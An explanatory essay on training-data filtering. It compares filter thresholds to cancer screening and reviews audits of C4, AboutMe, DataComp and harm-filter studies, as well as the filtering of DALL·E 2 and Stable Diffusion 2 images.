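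Researchers in Quebec and Germany tested neuroblastoma screening by comparing whole regions. In Quebec, doctors offered urine tests at three weeks and six months to all 476,603 children born over five years. Woods, Tuchman and colleagues reported in *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma* (1996) that 118 of these children had neuroblastoma, against 54.5 expected from American rates. Ontario and Minnesota, which did not screen, had about as many cases as expected. If screening had caught dangerous tumours early, Quebec should have had fewer advanced cases than expected in children over one. It had 22, against 14.4 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening found only 43 tumours, too few to explain the whole excess of about 63. Publicity for the programme may also have made parents and doctors more alert to the disease.

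Deaths did not fall either. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* gives Quebec's death rate as 1.11 times Ontario's (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.92). Deaths from neuroblastoma are so rare that the Quebec data alone could not rule out a one-third reduction.

*Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reports the German trial, which was larger. Researchers offered the test to about 2.6 million children in six states, of whom 1,475,773 took part, and used 2.1 million children in the other ten states as controls.

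| Per 100,000 children | Screened | Control states |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that had spread widely (stage 4) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deaths among children with neuroblastoma | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Screening found 149 tumours, or about 10 per 100,000 children tested. Schilling and colleagues estimated overdiagnosis at 7 per 100,000, which is about 70% of the tumours found. The National Cancer Institute puts the test's precision in Germany at 8.4%, so 84 of every 1,000 children with a positive result had neuroblastoma. Early diagnosis could have helped only about 25 of those 84. Woods (2021) reports in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* that, after at least ten years of follow-up, deaths were 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screened states and 3.8 in the others, a difference well within chance.

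Lowering the threshold would not have made the programme effective. In Quebec, 52 children fell ill after normal test results. When Woods and colleagues re-examined the children's stored samples, 49 had undetectable levels of the substances the test measures. Woods explains that many dangerous tumours do not release these substances, grow too quickly for screening to catch, or resist treatment even when small. The test mostly found tumours that were harmless or easily cured.

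Hisashige (2014) disputed the verdict, arguing that Quebec's first-stage test was less accurate than the one Japan adopted around 1990. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* compared 3.7 million screened Japanese children with 600,000 unscreened ones. By the age of six, about 15 per million screened children had died of neuroblastoma, compared with 33 per million unscreened children. But parents chose whether to have their children tested, and those who didn't may have differed in other ways that affected their children's survival. Katanoda reports that a Japanese team with a similar result wanted to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but the health ministry refused access to the death certificates.

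Japan stopped the programme after a review in 2003, and stopping it allowed a better test of Hisashige's claim. If screening had been halving deaths, they should have risen sharply afterwards. National mortality did not change substantially up to 2014, according to the National Cancer Institute's review, though better treatment could have hidden a small rise. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues found in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (2016) that diagnoses in Osaka before the age of one fell from 17.6 to 3.9 per 100,000 births, close to the rate before screening began.

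### Finding a cancer without treating it

Defenders of prostate screening reply that most of the damage comes from treatment, which doctors can now often avoid. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor a low-risk cancer with regular tests and operate only if it progresses. Brentnall and colleagues report that only about 8% of men newly diagnosed with low-risk cancer in England and Wales had radical treatment in 2021. Many doctors also use a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan to decide who needs a biopsy, which reduces the number of harmless cancers they find. Risk-based screening would go further by testing high-risk men more often and avoiding routine tests in old age.

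ERSPC's results in Rotterdam support part of this case. *From Screening to Mortality Reduction* reports that 32% of prostate cancer patients in the screening group had their prostate removed, compared with 14% in the control group. But surgery and radiotherapy became less common over time as doctors chose to monitor more cancers. Twelve extra diagnoses per death prevented would therefore cause less harm today than during the trial.

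Rosario objects that nobody yet knows whether MRI-based screening prevents as many deaths. A British trial called TRANSFORM is designed to test this. Surveillance also leaves a patient living with a cancer diagnosis, and some people would rather have the operation. Gentler treatment can improve a screening programme only if the programme saves lives, and neuroblastoma screening apparently did not.

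### Harmful documents that make no difference

A data filter can also correctly identify a harmful document whose removal brings no benefit. Suppose it removes a page with genuine instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Any expert would confirm that the page is harmful. But removing it might not change the model's behaviour, because the model might have learned nothing from one page, or might learn the same facts from other pages that the filter missed.

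These documents change the cost rule. Let q be the share of truly harmful documents whose removal makes a difference, and let C_FN be the damage that one of those would do. Suppose that the rest are as useful to the model as harmless documents. Keeping a document then has an expected cost of p × q × C_FN, and removing it costs (1 − p × q) × C_FP. Removal is the cheaper course when

p > (1/q) × C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

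If letting through a document that would make the model less safe is 1,000 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1% when only one harmful document in ten would have that effect. A developer can estimate the filter's precision by checking flagged documents by hand, but not q, the share of harmful documents that matter, because reviewers can judge what a document contains but not what a model would have learned from it. The number of harmful documents removed is no better as a measure of success, because it goes up whenever the threshold goes down, whether or not the model becomes safer.

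In medicine, the direct way to measure overdiagnosis would be to test men, hide the results from them and wait to see who fell ill. Brentnall and colleagues call such a study unethical and impractical. AI developers can do something close to it by training two models identically except that one is trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, as Anthropic has done. If both models are equally capable of the harmful task, the removals achieved nothing. To judge a lower threshold, developers need to train another model on data filtered at that threshold. Any difference between the two filtered models then comes from the extra documents removed.

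Comparing paired models measures the effect of a whole batch of documents but cannot show which ones mattered. The result may also depend on when the models are compared, as it did in the prostate trial. Two models that differ after their first training could become equally dangerous once somebody trains both further on the subject that was filtered out.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

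A positive screening test normally leads to another test, which corrects most false positives. Biopsies found no cancer in about three-quarters of the men with a raised PSA level. This follow-up is part of the reason screening programmes can tolerate low precision. A flagged document is usually deleted without a second check, so nobody discovers the mistake. But wrongly deleting a document does far less harm than removing a prostate unnecessarily, and a developer who keeps a copy can restore the document before training the next model.

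A filter's errors also fall largely on third parties, whom nobody asks for consent, whereas a man who takes a PSA test may benefit or suffer from it himself and can refuse it. Surveys of how many false alarms patients would accept for themselves therefore can't be used to decide how many a developer should impose on others.

Filtering also differs from cancer screening in that the benefit of removing one document depends on how many similar ones the filter misses. A lower threshold that catches the last few copies of a dangerous procedure could make removing all the others worthwhile too.

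## Whose text is removed: the C4 word list and later audits of filters

Wrongful removals affect people who wrote a page or appear in one, and these people rarely know that a filter exists. Several research teams have tried to find out who they are by sorting documents by dialect, region or identities mentioned, then comparing each group's removal rate, the share of its documents that a filter removes.

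### The C4 word list

The best-known audit concerns C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a training corpus for the language models T5 and Switch Transformer. C4 comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers removed very short pages and any page that a language detector gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English. They also removed every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally written to filter a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also the word "sex". One match is the lowest threshold that a word list allows, whereas the strict biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested required two.

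*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list step. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a banned word, so a threshold of one match removes long pages more often than short ones.

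Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list was also meant to catch hateful and otherwise offensive text, so its precision may be higher than 31%.

Dodge and colleagues then searched for words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. Documents mentioning a sexual orientation, such as "gay" or "bisexual", were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and classed 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones as non-offensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removals in this small sample seem to have been the kind the list was designed for. The removal rate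 is high partly because documents with these words are often sexual or offensive, probably since pornographic sites use both words as labels. Removal rates include both correct and wrongful removals, so a difference in removal rates between two groups does not by itself measure the difference in wrongful removals.

### Removal by dialect

The audit's most quoted figures concern dialects of English. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to one of four categories, then calculated how often the word list removed documents in each.

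| Category assigned | Removal rate | Share of C4 after filtering | Change in share due to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% | −38% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% | −27% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% | +0.1% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% | −1% |

The last column follows from the others. If a filter removes a share r of one group and a share R of the whole corpus, the group's share of the corpus is multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − R). The four removal rates imply that R is about 6.3%. For African American English the result is 0.58 / 0.937, or 0.62, which is a fall of 38%. (With the 7.6% that the document totals give for R, the fall is 37%.)

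The word list removed African American English almost seven times as often as White-aligned English. That ratio can make the damage look larger than it is, because the list did not make the dialect seven times rarer. Most of the scarcity predated the list, since the dialect's share was already only about 0.11% before the list was applied.

The same figures imply that about 96% of the removed documents were in White-aligned English and fewer than 1% were in African American English, the dialect with the highest removal rate. A developer who checked the filter by reading a few hundred random removals might see only one or two documents in African American English. To notice the disparity, the developer would have to calculate the removal rate for each dialect.

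### Can the dialect model be trusted?

These results depend on the model that assigned the categories, which Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It learns which words are typical of tweets from places where many residents are Black, Hispanic or white, and estimates how much of each vocabulary a text contains. Dodge and colleagues gave each document the category with the highest estimate. They used dialect partly because they considered determining an author's race infeasible and ethically questionable. But web pages are much longer than tweets and cover different subjects, and a word can be typical of a neighbourhood without belonging to a dialect.

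For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English, all of whom had studied linguistics, judge 1,054 texts from C4 that the model had assigned to the dialect. The annotators found recognisable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The model's scores are therefore badly miscalibrated, and its labels are least reliable where its scores are highest.

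If only about 40% of the documents labelled as African American English are really in it, the published removal rate of 42% is consistent with any removal rate for the genuine documents, from 0% to 100%. The list could have removed none of the genuine documents and 70% of the mislabelled ones, or all of the genuine documents and about 3% of the mislabelled ones.

Other evidence from Deas and colleagues makes the first possibility unlikely. They used a second program to look for grammatical features of the dialect, such as "He be driving" for a habitual action or the missing verb in "he running". Every feature was less frequent after the word list was applied, which suggests that the list removed documents with real dialect grammar at least as often as mislabelled ones. Document length may explain some of the drop, since longer documents are more likely to contain both dialect features and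 banned words. It seems safe to conclude that the list removed African American English disproportionately, but not that it removed 42% of it.

In Deas and colleagues' own counts, the number of labelled documents falls from 447,032 to 280,604, a removal rate of 37%. They used the same word list and the same dialect model, so the similar result is not independent confirmation. The dialect's share was between 0.007% and 0.18% in most of the 12 corpora they examined. In FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only highly educational pages, it was 0.0009%. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and most were more likely to keep White mainstream English than African American English. The gap was clearest for social media posts and song lyrics.

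### Filters for quality rather than harm

The C4 word list is a harm filter, meant to keep offensive material away from the model. Most filters that developers apply to web text are quality filters, which discard pages that would teach the model little. If a quality filter wrongly removes a page, useful text is lost, but if it misses a poor page, the result is usually just wasted computing power. Quality filters still matter when setting a harm threshold, because a document has to pass both filters. If 58% of a group's documents survive one filter and 80% survive the other, and the two act independently, only about 46% survive both.

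Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, relied on website owners' descriptions of themselves instead of guessing at identity from dialect. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' occupations, interests and locations from that page. Then they ran ten filters on one other page from each site: six quality filters and four language detectors that keep English pages. Four of the quality filters were classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to text that developers regard as good, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users link to.

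Developers have used these filters with many different thresholds, so Lucy and colleagues set each filter to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. Two of the language detectors gave so many pages the same score that the nearest possible cut-offs removed 5.2% and 8.7%. The sixth quality filter is a set of fixed rules developed for the language model Gopher, covering features such as length, repetition and common English words. The researchers kept its original thresholds, which removed over a quarter of all pages.

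Subject matter made the most difference. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% by counsellors. A classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages removed 33% of pages by home inspectors, over three times the overall rate. Many shop pages consist of product names and specifications around pictures, so a filter for prose gives them low scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower on the quality classifiers, but the relationship was weak.

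Region mattered less for quality filters than for language detectors. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One language detector, CLD2, removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones. It misclassified some English pages because they were full of local names. Other pages mixed languages, for example by printing the same text in English and Chinese. Whether it is wrong to remove a bilingual page depends on the developer's purpose for the corpus. Differences in topic did not explain the whole gap, since Asian pages still scored lowest on all the language detectors when the researchers controlled for topic.

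Not every difference disadvantaged the less powerful group. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

### Images and their captions

Developers often filter image datasets with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and its caption into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. They use this score to discard images whose captions do not describe them. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million captioned images from DataComp, a public collection for comparing filters. They kept the top 30% of pairs, which meant a threshold of 0.243 for their version of CLIP. Keeping the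 same share with another version would require a threshold of 0.281, so copying a threshold from one classifier to another can greatly change how much data is removed.

The filter removed pairs whose captions contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than those with other identity words. This resembles the result for C4, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs. Among non-English captions, those in Western European languages generally passed most often. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions.

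For the images themselves, Hong and colleagues used face-analysis software to guess gender and age in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but this had a large effect because the filter kept so few images. The two surpluses imply that roughly 25% of female faces and 29% of male faces passed, so male faces were about 15% more likely to pass. If the filter had kept 91% of female faces and 95% of male faces, a similar gap would have changed the ratio of male to female faces by only about 4%.

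A second method sorted the faces by race, based on their resemblance to reference photographs. The filter removed faces in the Asian cluster most often and those in the Black cluster least often, with the White and Latino clusters in between. A developer cannot assume that a filter will disadvantage the same groups as an earlier one. Hong and colleagues warn that these labels are estimates from biased software, and that pages about some groups may have worse captions.

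DataComp ran a separate filter for sexual images before the CLIP step. The audit still found many images from pornographic websites after both steps, so CLIP filtering removed harmless images without reliably removing explicit ones.

### The 2026 audit of harm filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier, who had earlier published a benchmark of harm-reduction filters, tested four such filters with a larger team in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026). They used sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a place of origin. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of the sexual terms used to filter C4. The others are Dolma, a toxicity classifier built for a training corpus of the same name, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The team ran both classifiers at their default thresholds. They also tested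 three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use.

The sexual-word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often. But the other filters did not follow the pattern:

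| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The disparity therefore comes from one old list, and a developer could avoid it by choosing a different filter.

The rates are also far too high to be removal rates for ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated them from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so each filter's rate depends on what the others flagged. Suppose the sexual-word list flags 100 of 10,000 transgender mentions and 100 of 10,000 cisgender mentions, and the other filters flag a further 30 transgender mentions and 106 cisgender ones. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is then 77% for transgender mentions (100 of 130) and 49% for cisgender mentions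 (100 of 206). These rates almost exactly match the published figures, even though the list in this example flags both groups equally often.

The published rates do not quite fit that description either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group must add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Some of the sentences must have come from outside the flagged set, so it is unclear what the 48.5% is a percentage of. The finding is plausible, because Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern for sexual orientation with the same list, but the size of the effect is unknown.

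Some regional results look even stranger. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central America, while Dolma flagged 8.1% of them. The guardrail Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% of mentions of other regions. Many copies of the same advertisement could produce numbers like these, and counting the separate websites would help rule that out.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. The first figure doesn't establish that the filters' precision is 11.5%, for two reasons.

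First, Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and a filter is probably wrong more often on those. For example, if half of a filter's flags agree with the guardrails, and 40% of these are correct compared with 5% of the rest, its precision is 22.5%. If only a fifth of the sampled flags agree with the guardrails, its precision in the sample is 12%.

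The question was also a problem because it asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. Their answers therefore combine a judgement about how harmful the sentence is with a judgement about how bad each error would be. They might have kept a sentence they considered mildly harmful because removing it seemed worse. One sentence came from an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad, and a student worried that sex workers could feel unrepresented without it. Someone more concerned about missing harmful text would have removed more. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Because there were only two annotators, with similar backgrounds, the 88.5% is best treated as their opinion.

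The audit also checked for harmful text that the filters had missed. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of these concerned privacy, intellectual property or politics, which the filters were not meant to detect. But one guardrail found 2,948 cases of toxic or demeaning language, which three of the four filters are meant to detect. These cannot all count as misses, because the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

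### When a detector misses one group's abuse

Audits of text filters mostly examine which harmless pages are removed. A detector can also be unfair by missing harm to one group more often than harm to others, and the clearest figures on this come from a tool for finding images of child sexual abuse. Amazon's scan could find only images that matched known ones. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier that estimates whether a new image shows abuse, along with a model card describing how the classifier was trained and how well it works.

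*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports the classifier's recall by race. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high for images tagged as Black.

Organisations use such classifiers to screen uploads and to decide which reports investigators should see first. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers this one free to approved organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The figures therefore do not describe any training corpus, but a corpus filter with the same weakness would change the mix of images that remain. If 20% of the abuse images in a corpus showed Black children,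 and the filter missed 39% of those and 13% of the others, about 43% of the remaining abuse images would show Black children.

The gap may be larger or smaller in real use. Rodriguez and colleagues say that it matters whether the test images are realistic, and they note that US racial categories do not measure appearance. They praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because other makers of such classifiers do not, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies' tools do better.

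### Why one threshold produces unequal errors

A single threshold treats equal scores the same way, but its error rates can still differ between groups of people. This can happen for two reasons, which call for different responses.

The same degree of harm can get different scores in different groups. A word list is the simplest case. As Dodge and colleagues point out, people consider a reclaimed slur less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. The word is therefore weaker evidence of abuse in some documents than in others, but the list removes every document that contains it. Harmless documents in African American English then score too high, and the filter's specificity for that dialect falls. A classifier that has seen few examples of one kind of harm gives such items lower scores, so its recall for that harm falls. Bowel screening has lower recall for women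 for a similar reason.

The other reason applies even to a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose each group has 1,000 documents and the classifier scores every document 0.1 or 0.6. These scores are the true probabilities of harm in both groups, and the developer removes everything above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents scoring 0.1 | 900 | 600 |
| Documents scoring 0.6 | 100 | 400 |
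| Harmful documents (base rate) | 150 (15%) | 300 (30%) |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless documents removed | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 160 of 700 (23%) |
| Harmful documents missed | 90 of 150 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

The classifier makes no mistake about either group, and a flag means the same thing in both. Yet a harmless document in group B is almost five times as likely to be removed as one in group A, only because more of group B's documents look risky. The classifier also lets through a larger share of the harmful documents in group A than in group B.

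This is a matter of arithmetic. The definitions of the four quantities imply that

share of harmless items removed = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate).

If a filter has the same recall and precision for two groups with different base rates of harmful items, it must remove a different share of each group's harmless items, unless its precision is 100% or it catches nothing. A developer can therefore choose which of these three measures to equalise, but cannot equalise them all.

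An auditor can tell the two causes apart by checking documents from each group that score just above the threshold. If these documents are harmful equally often in both groups, the filter applies the same standard to both, and the unequal error rates come from different mixes of documents. If 60% of them are harmful in one dialect and 20% in another, the scores are skewed. Neither removal rates by dialect nor recall by race can distinguish the two causes. The C4 list probably has both problems. Sexual content seems to be common on pages with the words "gay" and "lesbian", which raises removals even under a fair standard, and the list also ignores context.

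If the scores are skewed, retraining or recalibrating the classifier would help every group. If they are calibrated, the choice is harder. The cost rule treats two documents with the same probability of harm alike if errors on them do equal damage, but they may not. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pages in White-aligned English loses little when one more is removed, while a page in a rare dialect may be harder to replace. That would justify a higher threshold for the rare dialect, provided the developer can identify it reliably, which the tweet-trained model cannot do.

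### From removed pages to trained models

Removal rates do not measure what a model would have learned from the missing pages. Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on C4 will do worse on text by and about minorities, and they recommend against word lists, but their evidence for the prediction comes from the corpus. They also tested a model built on T5 for ethnic bias, using 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities. It tended to associate Jewish people with good traits and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The model may have picked up these attitudes from its corpus, though the researchers did not establish cause. The test also does not show that the word list was responsible, because they had no version of the model trained on text filtered without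 the list.

The missing pages may also be less useful for training than their number suggests. Deas and colleagues' annotators considered over a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 unsuitable for a model to imitate, or likely to reinforce stereotypes. Some texts seemed to be by people who do not speak the dialect, and a few came from companies' social media accounts. The annotators agreed on whether a text was stereotyped no more often than chance, so the exact proportion is unreliable. Still, restoring every removed page would bring back song lyrics and lists of search terms along with ordinary writing.

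The word list removed about 166,000 documents labelled as African American English from a corpus of 395 million. Restoring so few might make no measurable difference to a model, or it might matter a good deal because the model had so little of the dialect to learn from. Training one model on C4 with the word list applied and another on C4 without it could settle the question, and Dodge and colleagues have made both versions public. For a fair comparison, both models would need to train on the same number of tokens, since the list also removed a fifth of the text.

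## DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2: image filters that removed too much

While preparing DALL·E 2, an image generator it introduced in 2022, OpenAI trained one model on filtered images and another on unfiltered ones, the kind of comparison that C4 still lacks. It found that the filter had made the model draw fewer women. Later that year, Stability AI filtered the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 so strictly that it loosened the filter within two weeks. Both companies had knowingly accepted many wrongful removals to miss fewer images they wanted to remove. OpenAI repaired the damage by adjusting the remaining training data, and Stability AI by changing the filter's threshold.

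### How OpenAI built its filter

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In a post on the model's pre-training mitigations, OpenAI explains how it removed graphic violence and sexual content from this data. For each category, staff wrote a definition and gathered a few hundred images that did and did not fit it. These were too few to train a good classifier, so OpenAI added more through active learning, which uses the classifier's results to choose the images people label next.

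OpenAI improved its classifier in two ways. To reduce wrongful removals, it set the threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall and had people label the images that the classifier flagged. Most were harmless, so the classifier learned from its false alarms and the labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures. This method could not find harmful images with low scores, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. It then searched the whole collection for similar images and had people label those too.

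For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that it could always teach the model more later, whereas "it's much harder to make the model forget something". Under the cost rule, being able to add images later reduces C_FP to some extra training plus whatever users lose in the meantime, but only if somebody notices what is missing.

The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy. Its precision was therefore below 50%, and it wrongly removed millions of images. OpenAI did not publish the threshold or the recall. *GLIDE* (2021), which describes OpenAI's previous generator and a similar filtering method, reports that the team tuned a classifier for violent objects to miss fewer than 1% of them, and that the classifier missed none in a separate batch of 1,024 images. This is a weak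 test if violent images are rare. Even if the batch was a random sample, finding no misses is compatible with missed images making up as much as about 0.3% of the dataset, or 300,000 images out of 100 million.

### Fewer women in the data and in the pictures

OpenAI compared two GLIDE models with identical settings, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only images of men.

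OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 8.5% (0.86 / 0.94 = 0.915).

That seems too small a change to explain the pictures of CEOs. If the unfiltered model had drawn men 70% of the time, a filtered model that followed the new ratio would have drawn them about 72% of the time. Perhaps the filters removed an unusually large share of business photographs of women, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance. *GLIDE* describes an exaggeration of this kind. When asked for "a religious place", the model tended to draw church-like buildings, and it did so even more with guidance, a setting that makes images match the prompt more closely. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

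OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers were biased against harmless pictures of women. The C4 word list probably has both problems too. OpenAI published no figures that could separate the two.

The safety filters removed images disproportionately from one group, and this was probably the problem, rather than the number of images lost. In separate work on DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed nearly a quarter of the dataset because the images were near-copies of others, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on what was left. The safety filters removed only about a fifth as many images.

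### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI compensated for the filtering by giving some of the remaining images more weight during training. Its post gives the example of a dataset that is half dogs and half cats. A filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, leaving one dog for every two cats. Giving each remaining dog twice the weight of each cat restores the equal balance.

With real data, nobody knows in advance which categories a filter has made rarer, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find them. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained the classifier to estimate the probability, P, that an image came from the unfiltered one. An image of a kind that the filter often removes is more common in the unfiltered dataset, so its P is high. Each image in the filtered dataset then gets a weight of P / (1 − P), so an image with a P of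 0.8 gets a weight of 4. For the dogs and cats, this gives the following numbers.

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unfiltered dataset | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the filtered dataset | 33% | 67% |
| P (probability that the image is from the unfiltered dataset) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

The classifier has to be fairly crude. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and recognise every image the filter had removed. It would then be unable to distinguish between the remaining images and would give them all the same weight, so the weighting would correct nothing. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would learn broad categories such as "dog" instead.

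The method is similar to one in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), which estimates weights by comparing a biased dataset with a small reference dataset. OpenAI used its own unfiltered data as the reference, so the weights were meant to restore that data's original balance, even if that balance was itself biased.

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model using these weights. On the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias, the model's images became much more like those of the unfiltered model. When OpenAI weighted each caption by its image's weight, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their values before filtering. The frequencies of most other words it checked also moved closer to their values before filtering.

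Reweighting cannot restore the removed pictures. To make up for a 14% loss, each remaining picture of women needs to count about 1.16 times, but the model still sees fewer different women in fewer settings. Reweighting also cannot help if a filter removes every picture of some kind, because there are none left to reweight.

It also leaves the original bias in place, since the unfiltered model already drew mostly men as CEOs. OpenAI described a separate technique for that in its announcement on reducing bias in DALL·E 2. The technique applies when a prompt such as "firefighter" mentions a person without giving their race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it.

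Reweighting may have another drawback, which OpenAI did not discuss. Explicit images are much more common in the unfiltered dataset, so an explicit image that the filter missed could get a high weight. A missed image with a weight of 4 would affect training roughly as much as four missed images with a weight of 1. This effect is probably limited because the classifier is crude, but OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model produced more explicit pictures than the filtered model without reweighting.

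### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. It had trained the model on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images. It filtered the training images with a classifier from LAION, the organisation behind the collection. The classifier scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it "conservative".

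Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse. A model that can draw both children and pornography can combine them, and the company lets anyone download its models, so it cannot control how people use them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as telling users that the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", mostly sexual material). Removing images of children would have had side effects too. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that models trained without them had trouble with harmless prompts such as "playground" and "mother".

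Version 2.1 followed on 7 December with a cut-off of 0.98. Stability AI made it by further training the 2.0 models, which come in two image sizes. The table shows the total of the training steps (updates to the model) listed in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

| Model | Steps with cut-off 0.1 | Further steps with cut-off 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | 0 |
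| 2.1, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | 220,000 |
| 2.0, 768 pixels | 1,690,000 | 0 |
| 2.1, 768 pixels | 1,745,000 | 155,000 |

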